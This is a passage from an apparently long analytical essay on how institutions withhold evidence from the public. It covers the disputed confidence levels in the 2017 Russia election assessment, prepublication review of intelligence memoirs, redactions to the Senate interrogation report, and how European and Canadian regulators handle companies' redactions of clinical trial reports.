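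The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) gave the reasons for the split. (*Tradecraft* here means the methods of good analysis.) The assessment's first draft had a single finding that Russia aimed to weaken faith in democracy, damage Clinton and help Trump win. Several good sources supported the first two goals. NSA and a few others objected to high confidence in the third because it had few sources, no corroboration and another possible reading. The authors agreed to state it separately.

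NSA's objection was therefore useful even to people who never learned the reasons for it. Without the objection, the weakest of the three findings would probably have carried the same "high confidence" label as the other two.

The public version could also mislead readers about its sources. Its section on sourcing attributed insights into Russian efforts, and into Russian views of leading American figures, to "multiple corroborating sources". That may have been fair as a general description, but according to the CIA review, the "aspired" judgment depended mainly on one highly classified CIA report. Without that report, the judgment rested on public behaviour and on the reasoning that in a two-person race, hurting one candidate helps the other. The assessment also left out credible reporting that suggested Putin was more ambivalent about who won.

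### What later reviewers found

In April 2020 the Senate Intelligence Committee published the fourth volume of *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*. Republicans controlled the committee, and members of both parties supported its inquiry. The committee had read source documents and interviewed the people who drafted the assessment. It found no significant tradecraft problems and called the differing confidence levels "justified and properly represented".

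The committee's review, like its earlier report on CIA interrogation, was published with heavy redactions. The pages on the debate over confidence are almost entirely black. A few footnotes remain, including one that quotes the remark "One guy speaks for NSA". Readers learned that people who had seen the evidence vouched for the assessment, but not why NSA had disagreed.

The CIA carried out its own review five years later. John Ratcliffe, Trump's CIA director, ordered it in May 2025, and the agency released it in July. The reviewers called the overall assessment "defensible" and praised most of its analysis, which cited 173 reports from the three agencies and 74 open sources. But they concluded that the "aspired" judgment did not merit high confidence and that NSA's "moderate" confidence fitted the standards better. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the review found no reason to retract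 the judgment.

These positions are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggested, because a judgment can be true, or probably true, and still have too little support for high confidence. The Senate committee and the CIA reviewers disagree about whether the CIA and FBI had good enough grounds for their rating. The committee accepted that the agencies held different views, while the reviewers decided which agency was right.

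The two reviews also describe the process differently. The Senate committee noted the short timetable but thought the tradecraft was proper. The CIA reviewers wrote that the main authors had to produce a draft in under a week, that formal coordination with other agencies took under two days, and that unusual involvement by agency heads had made the analysis less rigorous. Both reported that the drafters said they had felt no pressure to reach particular conclusions.

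The sharpest factual conflict concerns the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump and Russia by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. The FBI had insisted on including it. The Senate committee found that the assessment summarised the dossier only in an annex and did not use it in the body or to support any judgment. The CIA reviewers found that the body cited the annex as the fourth item supporting the "aspired" judgment. The annex carried a disclaimer that analysts had not used the material to reach their conclusions. Possibly the dossier changed nobody's mind and the agencies still presented it as support. Even so, the committee's statement about the body is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' more specific account.

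The CIA reviewers also criticised the choice of participants. Agency heads had excluded the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau, which had dissented on Iraq's nuclear programme in 2002. The rule that agencies must report their disagreements has little effect if an agency likely to disagree never sees the draft.

Republican staff of the House Intelligence Committee had begun their own review in 2017. The committee's *Background on Development of the 2017 HPSCI Majority Staff Report* (2025) describes about 1,400 hours spent on the assessment and its sources, mostly in a CIA vault. The staff could check each citation, but they could not search the agencies' raw reporting, so they could not know about a relevant report that nobody had cited or given to them. Any review that checks a document against its own footnotes has this limit, because authors who overlook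 contrary evidence don't cite it.

The staff's report criticized the process behind the assessment and disputed the meaning of a clause in the crucial CIA report, which described Trump as the candidate "whose victory Putin was counting on". According to Racket News' *Russiagate Explained*, the House staff suggested that, since the information dated from July 2016, the clause might have meant that Putin expected Trump to win the Republican nomination. Expecting a victory is different from wanting one, so on this reading the clause would be weak evidence of Putin's aims. A senior CIA officer told the CIA reviewers that "five people read it five ways". The reviewers went back to the raw intelligence and decided that the original authors' reading fitted it best.

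Two groups with access to secret material had therefore drawn different conclusions from the same clause. Releasing the clause in 2017 would have shown readers that much of the argument was about how to interpret a few words, though it would not have ended the argument.

### The political dispute

The House report came out on 23 July 2025, the day after Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's Director of National Intelligence, declassified it. Her supporters and opponents have used the reviews to make much larger claims than the reviewers tested. Ratcliffe said that Trump had trusted him to help end the "weaponization of US intelligence" (The Washington Times, 2025). Gabbard accused Obama and other former officials of a treasonous conspiracy, according to the House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Response to DNI Gabbard's Claims on Russian Election Interference in 2016* (2025). The Washington Examiner's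 *Declassified documents appear to contradict several statements former CIA Director John Brennan* compared the documents with testimony from Brennan, who led the CIA in 2016, and found several apparent contradictions.

The Democrats reply that the assessment remains accurate, that at least four earlier investigations reaffirmed it, and that Gabbard has not named the crimes she alleges. Brian Taylor, a political scientist, said the CIA review did not change or even address the underlying evidence of interference (Maxwell School, *Taylor Talks to AP About CIA Report Criticizing Investigation of Russia's Support*, 2025). DiResta (2025), in *Retconning 'Russiagate'*, accused the CIA director of encouraging people to rewrite history.

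The CIA review does not fully support either side. The reviewers thought the rushed timetable raised questions about a political motive in the White House, and they documented failings in one judgment. But they did not find that officials had invented Russian interference, and they warned against treating the problems with that judgment as signs of wider failure. The Democrats cite the review as confirmation that the dossier played no role in the conclusions, but the passage they quote praises the assessment's clear statements of confidence and doesn't mention the dossier, which the reviewers criticise elsewhere.

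### When protecting sources justifies the gap

The agencies defended the 2017 redactions by saying that publishing the full basis for their judgments would "reveal sensitive sources or methods" and endanger future collection. This is a strong reason to withhold the CIA report on Putin's intentions. Few people would have known what Putin was counting on in July 2016. If the agencies had quoted the report six months later, Russian investigators could have asked who had been in a position to know, and a source might have gone to prison or died.

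Some general descriptions could pose the same danger. Russia might infer from a statement such as "We rely mainly on one report" that the CIA had a rare and valuable source. But the agencies had less reason to hide why NSA had lower confidence. By their own definitions, high confidence usually required good information from several sources, and moderate confidence meant that corroboration was insufficient. Saying that NSA wanted more corroboration would have revealed very little beyond what the word "moderate" already implied. The agencies could probably also have disclosed that some reporting suggested Putin was ambivalent, without describing where it came from.

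In the Iraq case, officials were concerned about more than protecting their sources. They told the Senate committee that they left disagreements between agencies out of unclassified papers because the country concerned might learn which cover story would sound believable. If Iraq found out that American experts thought the tubes were for rockets, it could offer that explanation whether or not it was true. The concern is reasonable, but Iraq could already read in the white paper that "some" specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons. Leaving out the Energy Department's name might have made Iraq's explanation slightly less convincing, but it also deprived American readers of the best reason to take the doubters seriously.

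Officials also left out the judgments about when Saddam would use his weapons. One told the committee that including them would have been "basically telling Saddam what we think he is thinking". This worry is legitimate shortly before a war, since an enemy can exploit knowing what his opponents expect. But Congress needed to know whether attacking Iraq would make Saddam more likely to use his weapons.

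Senator Bob Graham, the committee's chairman, asked for some of this material on 4 October. CIA Director George Tenet replied three days later in *Letter to Senator Graham from CIA Director George J. Tenet* (Tenet, 2002). He defended the omissions by citing the need to protect sources and methods and the risk of showing Saddam what American intelligence could and could not do. He then released several of the judgments, including that Iraq appeared "for now" to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States. He also released an exchange in which an intelligence official had told senators that Saddam was unlikely to start an attack with weapons of mass destruction in the foreseeable future, but that the chance he would use them if the United States attacked was "pretty high".

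Tenet released the agencies' judgment that Iraq was showing restraint, but he still withheld their explanation, which was that Iraq feared giving Washington a stronger case for war. He also withheld their low confidence about when Saddam would use his weapons. The explanation might have helped Saddam understand how American analysts saw him. The confidence level would have revealed something about the limits of American intelligence, which was one of the things Tenet wanted to hide, so publishing even a plain statement of doubt can harm security. Tenet had a better case for omitting the confidence level than the drafters had for deleting "we judge", which would have revealed almost nothing to Iraq.

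The case for secrecy also changes with time. House Republicans sent their criticism of the 2017 assessment to the CIA's inspector general in December 2018, and Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, asked for a declassification review in the autumn of 2020, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ratcliffe sends watchdog referral and begins declassification on classified House GOP report*. The public waited almost five more years to read the criticism. By then a source might have retired, fled or died, so a redaction that was necessary in 2017 may have protected nobody by 2025. The release doesn't prove that the danger had passed, because officials with a political interest in publishing may accept a risk that others would not.

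## Security review of writing by people with clearances

American intelligence agencies edited their own findings for the public in 2002 and 2017, and they also edit what former employees write about them. A retired CIA officer whose memoir accuses the agency of wrongdoing must submit the manuscript to the agency before showing it to an editor, an agent or a lawyer without clearance. This process, called *prepublication review*, puts the author in much the same position as an evaluator whose contract requires OpenAI's written approval to publish. But the government has reviewed manuscripts for more than fifty years, and in a few cases readers can compare what an agency first tried to remove with what it finally removed.

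### Who must submit and what reviewers may remove

People take on a duty to submit their writing for review when they sign a secrecy agreement in return for access to classified information. Every intelligence agency holds at least some former employees to this duty for life, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How the Biden Administration and Congress Can Fix Prepublication Review*. A 2007 CIA rule applied to novels, screenplays and letters to the editor (Federation of American Scientists, 2008). The Defense Intelligence Agency's guide, *PrePublication Review*, lists podcasts, book reviews and résumés for public websites among the works that need review.

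For decades each agency had its own rules. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee asked for a fairer, faster and more uniform process, but officials were still writing one more than two years later, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018). The Director of National Intelligence issued it in July 2024 as Intelligence Community Directive 711. The directive requires people to submit anything that a "fully-informed person" might reasonably think contains or derives from classified intelligence. Some readers objected that they would have to submit everything, because nobody can know what a fully informed person would think. ODNI's *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711* (2025) responds that authors need not submit material if they have a factual basis for believing that an informed professional would not consider it classified. For example,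 they would not need to submit a passage that only repeats an official statement.

Reviewers can forbid authors to publish classified information. They can also "request" the removal of unclassified information restricted by another law, but the directive doesn't make clear whether they can withhold approval if the author refuses. Just Security's *The New Intelligence Community Directive on Prepublication Review* (October 2024) reports that agencies have objected to material that was merely embarrassing to officials or that they thought inaccurate. However, Curlee (2026), a former CIA analyst, writes in *The Censorship Machine* that the agency's board cleared every word of her essay and "redacts only classified information". Both accounts may be right, since agencies differ and her essay mainly attacks the White House.

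The directive sets a target of 30 business days for most reviews and 90 days for books. An author whose request fails has 60 business days to appeal, and a different official decides the appeal, ideally within another 30. The agency must tell the author which passages it rejects. It must also record its reasons, but it doesn't have to share them. This weakens the appeal, because the author is supposed to supply evidence that a passage is not classified and may have to do so without knowing why the agency rejected it.

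The time limits are only targets. Just Security reports that reviews of books have sometimes taken years under agency policies that called for an answer within 30 days, and it supports proposals to treat a missed deadline as approval. Without such a rule, an agency can suppress timely criticism that contains no secrets by delaying the review until people have lost interest.

### What the courts settled

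Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published *Decent Interval*, a book about the agency's work in South Vietnam, without submitting it for the agency's review. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained nothing classified. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that Snepp still had to give up all his profits because he had broken his promise to let the agency review the book first. He had received about $60,000 in advances by the time the government sued. The majority reasoned that a former officer can't always tell which facts are dangerous to reveal. It also relied on the CIA director's testimony that some sources had stopped working with the agency in the months after books like Snepp's appeared. Three justices dissented, arguing that the agreement existed to protect secrets and that Snepp had revealed none.

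*Snepp* settled that authors must submit their writing for review, but left open how closely a judge should examine what the agency removes. That question came up when Ralph McGehee, another former CIA officer, wrote an article accusing the agency of deceiving the world about the revolt in El Salvador. He supported the accusation with examples of earlier CIA disinformation in Iran, Vietnam, Chile and Indonesia. The CIA took four days to refuse permission to publish parts of the article, including details of the Indonesian operation, and *The Nation* printed it without those parts.

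The D.C. Circuit's *McGehee v. Casey* (1983) held that the CIA could censor properly classified information but had no legitimate interest in censoring unclassified material. Under the ruling, judges should consider each decision afresh and require a specific explanation of how the deleted words would be likely to cause harm. But they should defer to the agency's judgment of how harmful publication would be and check only that its reasons are "rational and plausible", which means they can easily accept a reason that is plausible but wrong. In this case, the judges read both sides' sworn statements in private and upheld the CIA's deletions.

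Five former officials brought a broader challenge in 2019. In *Edgar v. Coats*, filed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, they sued the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Defense and the heads of the CIA and NSA. Their complaint argued that review should apply only to people who had held the government's most closely guarded secrets. The Intercept (2019) contrasted how ordinary intelligence staff were treated with how easily senior Trump officials left government and sold memoirs. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose region includes Virginia and Maryland, rejected the case in 2021 in *Edgar v. Haines*. It found the review systems "reasonable" and clear enough about what authors must submit and what reviewers may cut, according to Justia's *Civil Rights Opinion Summaries*. Because the court upheld a dismissal, the agencies never had to produce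 evidence at trial of how often their reviewers removed too much.

### Harmless facts that reveal a secret together

An agency can defend a removal that looks silly by arguing that a trivial fact may reveal something sensitive to someone who already knows related facts. Judges have accepted this *mosaic argument* since at least 1972, and it is one of their main reasons for deferring to the CIA.

An invented example shows why. A memoir mentions an unnamed source in a foreign ministry with 10,000 employees. It reveals that he visited Vienna one spring, that he reads Arabic and that he had seen a particular report. Suppose 1 employee in 100 made that trip, 1 in 20 reads Arabic and 1 in 50 saw the report. Each fact alone leaves at least 100 suspects. But if the three traits are unrelated, the number of employees who would have all of them by chance is

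$$10{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{50} = 0.1$$

The ministry's investigators would probably find only one man who fits.

The argument that harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined is sound, but a reviewer who doesn't have to name the other facts can use it to defend almost any cut. To show that a fact is harmless, an author would have to know everything a hostile intelligence service knows.

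*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), which sets the general rules for classification, lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts only if together they reveal an additional connection that qualifies for classification and that the separate facts do not already reveal. In the example, a reviewer could justify breaking up the combination but not removing every fact in it. If the author cut the trip to Vienna and kept the rest, about ten other employees would also fit the description.

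### The ban on hiding embarrassment

The same order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to spare anyone embarrassment. The order that governed McGehee's article had a similar ban. Neither this rule nor the one on combined facts had changed by late 2026. *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), from ISOO, the office that oversees the classification system, confirms that Obama's order still defines the rules. But a president could replace that order without Congress, because classification rests almost entirely on executive orders. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* criticized this reliance on executive orders in September.

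The order's ban on classifying information to avoid embarrassment is weaker than it sounds because it depends on the official's purpose. If there was also a security reason, an author would have great difficulty proving that the purpose was to avoid embarrassment. The order also says that officials should not classify information if they significantly doubt the need to, but this rule doesn't give anyone a right to go to court.

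Authors can't use the order's complaints procedure either. It lets people who properly hold classified information challenge its status before an impartial official and then appeal to a panel of senior officials from several agencies, but the order excludes documents that authors must submit for prepublication review. In 1975 the Fourth Circuit told two authors that a similar committee offered them a far more effective remedy than any judge could. Even if the panel accepted their cases, today's authors would probably wait a long time. In August 2026 it had more than 1,200 appeals of other kinds outstanding, over half of which had reached it because an agency missed a deadline.

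Political officials have also intervened after professional reviewers had finished. According to Just Security, a career reviewer and a colleague spent hundreds of hours on successive drafts of *The Room Where It Happened*, by Donald Trump's former national security adviser John Bolton. The career reviewer concluded that no classified information remained, but officials at the National Security Council and the White House told her not to issue a decision. A political appointee with no experience of such work then began a second review, apparently to delay a book that criticised the president. The 2024 directive requires reviews to be free from political bias but doesn't bar political appointees from taking part.

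### Two books with visible deletions

Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, and John Marks, formerly of the State Department, submitted the manuscript of *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence* to the agency in the early 1970s. The CIA demanded 339 deletions. After negotiations it insisted on 168, according to the Fourth Circuit's *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby* (1975). Knopf published the book in 1974 with blanks where the CIA still objected and bold type for the passages where it had dropped its objections.

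The bold type let readers see which passages the CIA had called secret and then declined to defend. One restored passage describes Richard Helms, the CIA's director, mispronouncing "Malagasy" at a meeting of the National Security Council. Publishing it might have embarrassed Helms slightly, but it seems unlikely to have helped a foreign power.

Knopf and the authors also went to court over the 168 remaining passages. Four deputy directors of the CIA testified that the information was classified, but for most of the passages they couldn't say who had classified it. The trial judge suspected they were deciding what was secret after reading the manuscript, which they denied. He found the government had proved its case for only 26 of the passages.

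The Fourth Circuit threw out that ruling because it thought the judge had demanded too much proof. If a passage contained sensitive information that also appeared in a document stamped secret, the court would presume that an official had classified it properly. The appeals judge who wrote the opinion had read only some of the disputed passages. The figure of 26 therefore shows how much the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof, and doesn't measure how many of the passages were dangerous. Eight years later, the D.C. Circuit refused to rely on such a presumption when the agency had given no rational explanation.

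Anthony Shaffer's *Operation Dark Heart* (2010) allows a fuller comparison of original and redacted text. Shaffer was an Army Reserve officer who had worked for the Defense Intelligence Agency in Afghanistan, and the Army Reserve cleared his manuscript. By the time the Defense Intelligence Agency saw it and objected, the publisher had printed about 10,000 copies. The Pentagon bought nearly all of them for about $47,000 and destroyed them, and the publisher printed a second version with passages blacked out. But some review copies of the first version had gone out, and journalists compared the two.

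Some of what the Pentagon blacked out was common knowledge. It removed "the Fort", a familiar nickname for NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade, and the location of the CIA's training centre at Camp Peary, which was on Wikipedia. It also removed Shaffer's cover name, Stryker, which came from a John Wayne film. The mosaic argument hardly justifies redacting a nickname that any foreign intelligence service would already know. It applies better to the cover name, since someone who had met "Stryker" in Afghanistan could have used the name to trace Shaffer's contacts.

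Shaffer sued, and in early 2013 the Defense Department told him that almost 200 of about 430 deleted passages, or 46%, were no longer classified. The CIA had dropped a similar share of its demands, half, in the 1970s. These figures don't show that half of all such deletions are unjustified. The CIA may have asked for more than it needed so that it could bargain, and some of Shaffer's passages may have become harmless between 2010 and 2013. Both authors also had publishers and lawyers willing to fight. Still, if an agency gives up half its deletions under pressure, many unnecessary ones probably remain in books whose authors can't afford to sue.

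The black bars in Shaffer's book also let anyone who owned both versions find the passages in the first that the Pentagon considered sensitive. A general summary in place of the bars would have made that harder.

### The Senate report on CIA interrogation

The Senate Intelligence Committee had much more bargaining power than a retired officer. On 13 December 2012 it voted 9 to 6 to approve a report of more than 6,000 pages on the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. The committee concluded that the programme had been brutal and ineffective and that the CIA had misled others about it. In April 2014 it voted 11 to 3 to seek publication of the findings and a summary of about 500 pages. The White House let the CIA go first in deciding what to remove.

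The committee received the redacted summary on 1 August. A day earlier, the CIA had admitted that its officers had improperly searched computers that the committee's staff used for the inquiry. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, said that more than 85% of the text remained and that half of the redactions were in footnotes. But the committee used the footnotes to cite and quote the CIA's own records. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, said the redactions obscured facts that supported its findings, and she refused to publish the summary. Senator Carl Levin added that some of the redacted information had already appeared in a public report by another Senate committee.

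The argument over the next four months was largely about pseudonyms. The committee had replaced the real names of undercover CIA officers with invented ones so that readers could follow each person through the report. The CIA wanted the invented names removed too, because it feared that someone could identify an officer by combining a pseudonym with the dates, places and jobs attached to it. This is the mosaic argument, and it was serious here because exposure could have endangered officers and their families.

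But the same connections provided much of the evidence. If a report describes five failures and blacks out one officer's name in each, the failures look like separate events, even though the blanks could stand for anywhere from one to five people. There are 52 ways to group the five blanks by person, and pseudonyms would show readers which one was true. Readers could then tell whether an officer who had ordered harsh treatment also vouched for its results, or whether the CIA had promoted someone after a serious mistake.

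The final version of the summary came out on 9 December 2014, just under two years after the committee's first vote and eight months after its second. About 7% of it was blacked out, less than half the share in August. Under a compromise between the White House and the committee, it used pseudonyms for the secret prisons, such as "COBALT", and for the two psychologists who had designed the interrogation methods as contractors, but for hardly any CIA officers. Readers could therefore follow events at one prison more easily than one official's actions over several years. Later that month, Jane Mayer reported in *The New Yorker* that a single senior officer had been involved in several of the failures the summary described, which readers could not have learned from the summary alone.

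The percentage is a poor guide to what readers lost. In a text of 250,000 words, a thousand pseudonyms would make up only 0.4%, so an agency could remove them all and still truthfully say that more than 99% of the text was intact. The CIA's concern about safety and the committee's concern about accountability were also harder to reconcile than in most disputes over redaction, because the links between events that could endanger officers were also the committee's evidence. The committee could have offered replacement text stating that one unnamed officer was involved in, say, three of the failures, without saying which three. That would have told readers about the pattern while revealing much less about the officer.

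The committee got more of the redacted text restored than most authors could because it had other ways to publish. Senate rules let it begin a process for releasing classified information over the president's objection, and the Constitution protects senators from prosecution for what they say in debate. But the committee was short of time, because Republicans, most of whom opposed the report, had won the Senate in November and would take over the committee in January.

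### What the authors could credibly claim

An author who has been through review can credibly say that the agency did not block the remaining text. Under Directive 711, however, approval does not imply "endorsement, authentication, or official acknowledgment", so a publisher who advertises a memoir as cleared by the CIA has shown only that the CIA found nothing in it to forbid.

Deletions can support an author's credibility more than approval does. The Fourth Circuit ruled that former officials can't freely repeat a secret that has already leaked to the press, because readers are more likely to believe people who were in a position to know than anonymous reports. The CIA's objections similarly support the passages that Marchetti and Marks printed in bold. The agency once insisted that these passages were secret, and they are probably at least partly true, since it would have had little reason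 to classify a fantasy. This isn't proof, because reviewers have also objected to statements that they thought were false.

An author can't credibly ask readers to assume that the missing evidence was conclusive. McGehee's accusation about El Salvador reached the public, but with less supporting detail. For the rest, readers could rely on either McGehee, who was a critic of the CIA, or the CIA, which he was accusing. The judges who read the deleted parts said only that publishing them could do serious damage. They didn't say whether those parts supported his case, because nobody had asked them to. In a separate statement, Judge Patricia Wald pointed out that neither the CIA nor the court had considered the public's interest in knowing what its intelligence agencies had done. She thought some institution should weigh that interest against the danger, but that judges didn't have the authority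 to do it.

The Senate committee could claim more because it cited the CIA's own cables and emails by date, and because the CIA and the committee's Republicans published long rebuttals on the same day. If the committee had misquoted a cable, opponents with access to the original had every reason to point it out. Readers of the summary still can't see the cables, but they can see which claims the CIA disputed.

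None of these authors could speak for people who never submitted anything. Just Security reports that some writers give up because of the delays, and that others have turned down government jobs to avoid a lifetime of review. Curlee argues that fear of retaliation now silences far more people than the CIA's reviewers do. She also describes a nondisclosure agreement, proposed by the Trump administration in May 2026, that would cover nearly everything federal employees learn at work, including "pre-decisional or deliberative material". A former official who expects to lose a job or a clearance for publishing an essay may decide not to write it, which leaves no deleted passage to restore.

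## Drug trial reports and what companies may black out

A company that wants to sell a medicine must give a regulator detailed reports of its trials, and in the European Union and Canada the regulator later publishes many of them. The company can propose redactions, but the regulator decides whether its commercial reasons are good enough. By contrast, a CIA reviewer who cuts a passage from a memoir works for the agency that wants it cut. Researchers have compared formerly confidential trial evidence with what companies and journals told the public, so the effects of withholding are easier to measure for drug trials than for intelligence or AI.

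### What a clinical study report contains

A *clinical study report* is a company's record of one trial, written for regulators. It covers how the company planned the trial and what it changed along the way, who took part, who dropped out, and the results for each outcome. It also lists side effects and usually includes *case narratives*, which are short accounts of individual patients who died or became seriously ill. The appendices include the protocol (the plan for the trial), a blank copy of the form for recording patients' data, and the statistical methods.

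These reports are long. In 2025, the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the EU, published 4,861 documents from the study-report section of applications, averaging about 490 pages each (European Medicines Agency, 2026). A journal article about a trial often has around ten pages, so its authors have to leave out most of this material, and they choose what to keep.

That choice can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose a trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes and the drug affects none of them. Under the usual statistical test, each outcome has a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck, so the chance that at least one does is

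$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

If a drug trial measured 20 outcomes, the authors could write an article about only one of them. Someone with the study report could see the other 19 results and check in the protocol which outcome the company had originally chosen as the main one.

*Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes* (Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues, 2013) compared companies' study reports with journal articles and public registries for 101 trials. The study reports gave complete information on 86% of the outcomes that matter to patients, compared with 39% for the articles and registries combined. A study report is still the company's own account, but it gives a sceptical reader much more to check.

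### How Policy 0070 works

The European Medicines Agency publishes these reports under Policy 0070, which it adopted in October 2014. It published the first reports two years later. In the current text, the European Medicines Agency (2019) considers clinical data generally not commercially confidential, except for information that is not already public and whose disclosure "may undermine the legitimate economic interest" of the company. The policy covers study reports, three of their appendices, and the company's overview and summaries of the evidence, but not yet the separate data records for each patient.

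While the European Medicines Agency is still evaluating a drug, it sends the company a list of the documents it expects to publish. The company has 14 days to object to anything on the list, according to the agency's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As) on the External Guidance* (2025). The company then submits copies of the documents with its proposed redactions highlighted.

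For each document in which it proposes commercial redactions, the company fills in a *justification table*. In each row, it lists the exact words it wants to remove, with their page and section, and explains how publishing them would harm its business. It also ticks a box to confirm that it has checked whether the information is already public. The agency enters its decision and reasons in the last two columns.

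The European Medicines Agency (2016) tells companies that declaring information confidential is not enough to justify redacting it. A company that wants to hide part of a laboratory test must say which part is new and how releasing it would do damage. The agency gives realistic examples of explanations it would reject, such as that readers might interpret safety information "out of context", or that a method took much time and money to develop. A bare label such as "intellectual property protection", which Anthropic gave for four redactions in 2026, would not be enough either.

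The agency also tells companies to mark only the words or figures that need protection. If a dose is confidential, for example, "2.5 mL/kg" becomes "xx mL/kg", and readers still learn what the company measured. The agency does not accept side effects, statistical methods or changes to the protocol as commercial secrets, because readers need them to understand the trial.

After the agency has ruled on each row, the company prepares a final version and the agency publishes it. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Clinical data publication*, commercial redactions appear as black boxes with red labels, and privacy redactions as light blue boxes with black labels. Readers can therefore see where something is missing and the general reason, but not the company's argument, because the agency does not publish the justification tables.

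A company that disagrees with a ruling can ask the EU's General Court to suspend it. The agency then publishes the documents with the disputed passages hidden, so the dispute doesn't delay the whole report. It replaces this version once the court has decided.

Some redactions are temporary. The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of changes to the 'External guidance'* (2025) describes new guidance for trials that are still *blinded*, meaning participants or researchers don't know who is getting the drug. Publishing interim results could reveal this and spoil the trial, so the company may temporarily redact them.

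### How much the agency removed

The European Medicines Agency's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) covers the first year of publication. The agency published 3,279 documents on 50 medicines, totaling 1,308,244 pages. Companies proposed 454 commercial redactions, with each passage counted once per document however often it appeared. The agency rejected 345 of them, or 76%. The rest affected 134 pages, about 0.01% of the total.

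| Agency's reason for rejecting a redaction | Times used |
|---|---|
| The company did not adequately explain the harm | 216 |
| The information was already public | 172 |
| It was common knowledge in the field | 61 |
| Readers needed it to understand the trial or the decision | 57 |
| The explanation did not match the text | 50 |

The agency could give more than one reason for a rejection, so the column adds up to more than 345.

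The kinds of information the agency let companies remove are better evidence of what readers lost than the 0.01% figure. The largest categories were the exact composition of products (39 cases), details of laboratory methods (24) and plans for future development (18). No category covered trial results or side effects, so these redactions probably did little to hide whether a drug worked.

If the companies had decided for themselves what to redact, the reports would have had about four times as many commercial redactions. This does not show bad faith, since it was the policy's first year and some companies may have asked for too much because they did not yet know the standard. But in 172 cases, the company asked to redact information that was already public.

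Companies removed much more to protect patients' privacy. They blacked out case narratives completely in 27 of the 54 applications and partly in 11, while the other 16 had no patient identifiers or no narratives. In 11 applications they also redacted all the side effects listed in the study reports. This is a serious loss for anyone studying safety, because a table might give "agitation" as the reason two patients left a trial when only the narratives would show that both had tried to kill themselves.

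The agency had less control over these redactions because it comments on a company's method of protecting patients but does not formally approve it. Privacy is also a stronger reason than commerce for removing a narrative, particularly when a disease is so rare that an age and a country could identify someone. Still, companies often removed whole narratives without measuring the risk of identification. The agency's guidance describes a simple way to measure it by dividing 1 by the number of participants who share the same identifying details. If 11 people share them, the chance of picking the right one is 1 in 11, or about 0.09, the maximum the agency recommends.

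Only 4 applications in the first year used a numerical measure like this. In 2025, 31 of 92 did, and another 17 combined it with a qualitative judgment. The agency now says it cannot accept the removal of whole narratives as a general rule, and a company that removes them must explain why in a report the agency publishes.

### What the EU Court of Justice decided

PTC Therapeutics, which makes the rare-disease drug Translarna, tried to stop the agency from releasing one of the company's study reports to a competitor. It argued that the entire report should be presumed confidential. Advocate General Hogan, the court's adviser on the case, agreed that such a presumption should apply, according to *Clinical Trial Data Are Presumptively Confidential, Opines EU Advocate General* (Kelly and Ewert, 2019).

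The Court of Justice of the European Union did not follow his advice in its judgment of 22 January 2020 in *PTC Therapeutics International v EMA*, summarised in *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020). The court held that an EU body may presume that a category of documents is confidential, but doesn't have to. It can instead examine each document and decide which passages need protection, as the agency had done with PTC's report.

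A company that objects must identify the passages and explain how their release would "specifically and actually" harm its interests. A general fear that someone might misuse the data is not enough. The courts judge the agency's decision on the information the agency had at the time, so the company must give its explanation before the agency decides, which PTC had not done.

The judgment allows an agency to be open but does not require it to be. The court left presumptions of confidentiality available, so a future agency less interested in transparency could try to use them.

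Delay can also keep documents from readers who have a right to them. In 2025 the agency refused only 14 requests for documents outright, but it had not started processing another 421 in its queue.

### Canada and the United States in 2026

Canada also publishes companies' study reports, under rules that have the force of law. Under the Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Food and Drug Regulations (Public Release of Clinical Information)* (2019), registered in March of that year, most of the clinical information in a drug application stops counting as confidential business information once the regulator, Health Canada, has made its final decision on the drug.

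Bereskin & Parr's *Health Canada Ordered to Release Clinical Trial Information to Researcher* describes the two exceptions the government proposed. One covers information that could give competitors clues about a drug's future uses, and the other covers tests and methods that only the manufacturer uses. These are close to what the European agency accepts. The note also describes a ruling that Health Canada had to give a researcher trial data without requiring him to keep it secret.

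Health Canada reviews the justification for each proposed redaction and accepts or rejects it, according to Certara's *Summary of Health Canada's Public Release of Clinical Information Initiative*. The agency had posted 166 records by 14 November 2025, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL. The Canadian and European agencies are testing a joint process in which one reviews the redactions and both publish the result.

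The United States has no equivalent programme. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes its own reviews of the drugs it approves. These reviews are valuable because FDA statisticians reanalyse the companies' data, but the agency does not routinely publish the companies' study reports. In 2018 it invited companies to volunteer reports for a pilot, but it published reports on only one drug and ended the pilot in 2020.

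People can request study reports under the US Freedom of Information Act, but companies have a stronger position there than in Europe. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that business information is confidential if its owner keeps it private in practice and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy, even without proof that its release would cause substantial competitive harm. A separate rule requires agencies to foresee harm before they withhold anything. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a case about trial data for a muscular dystrophy drug, a federal appeals court held that commercial harm to the manufacturer satisfied that rule and upheld the FDA's redactions.

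### What people found in the withheld evidence

#### Tamiflu

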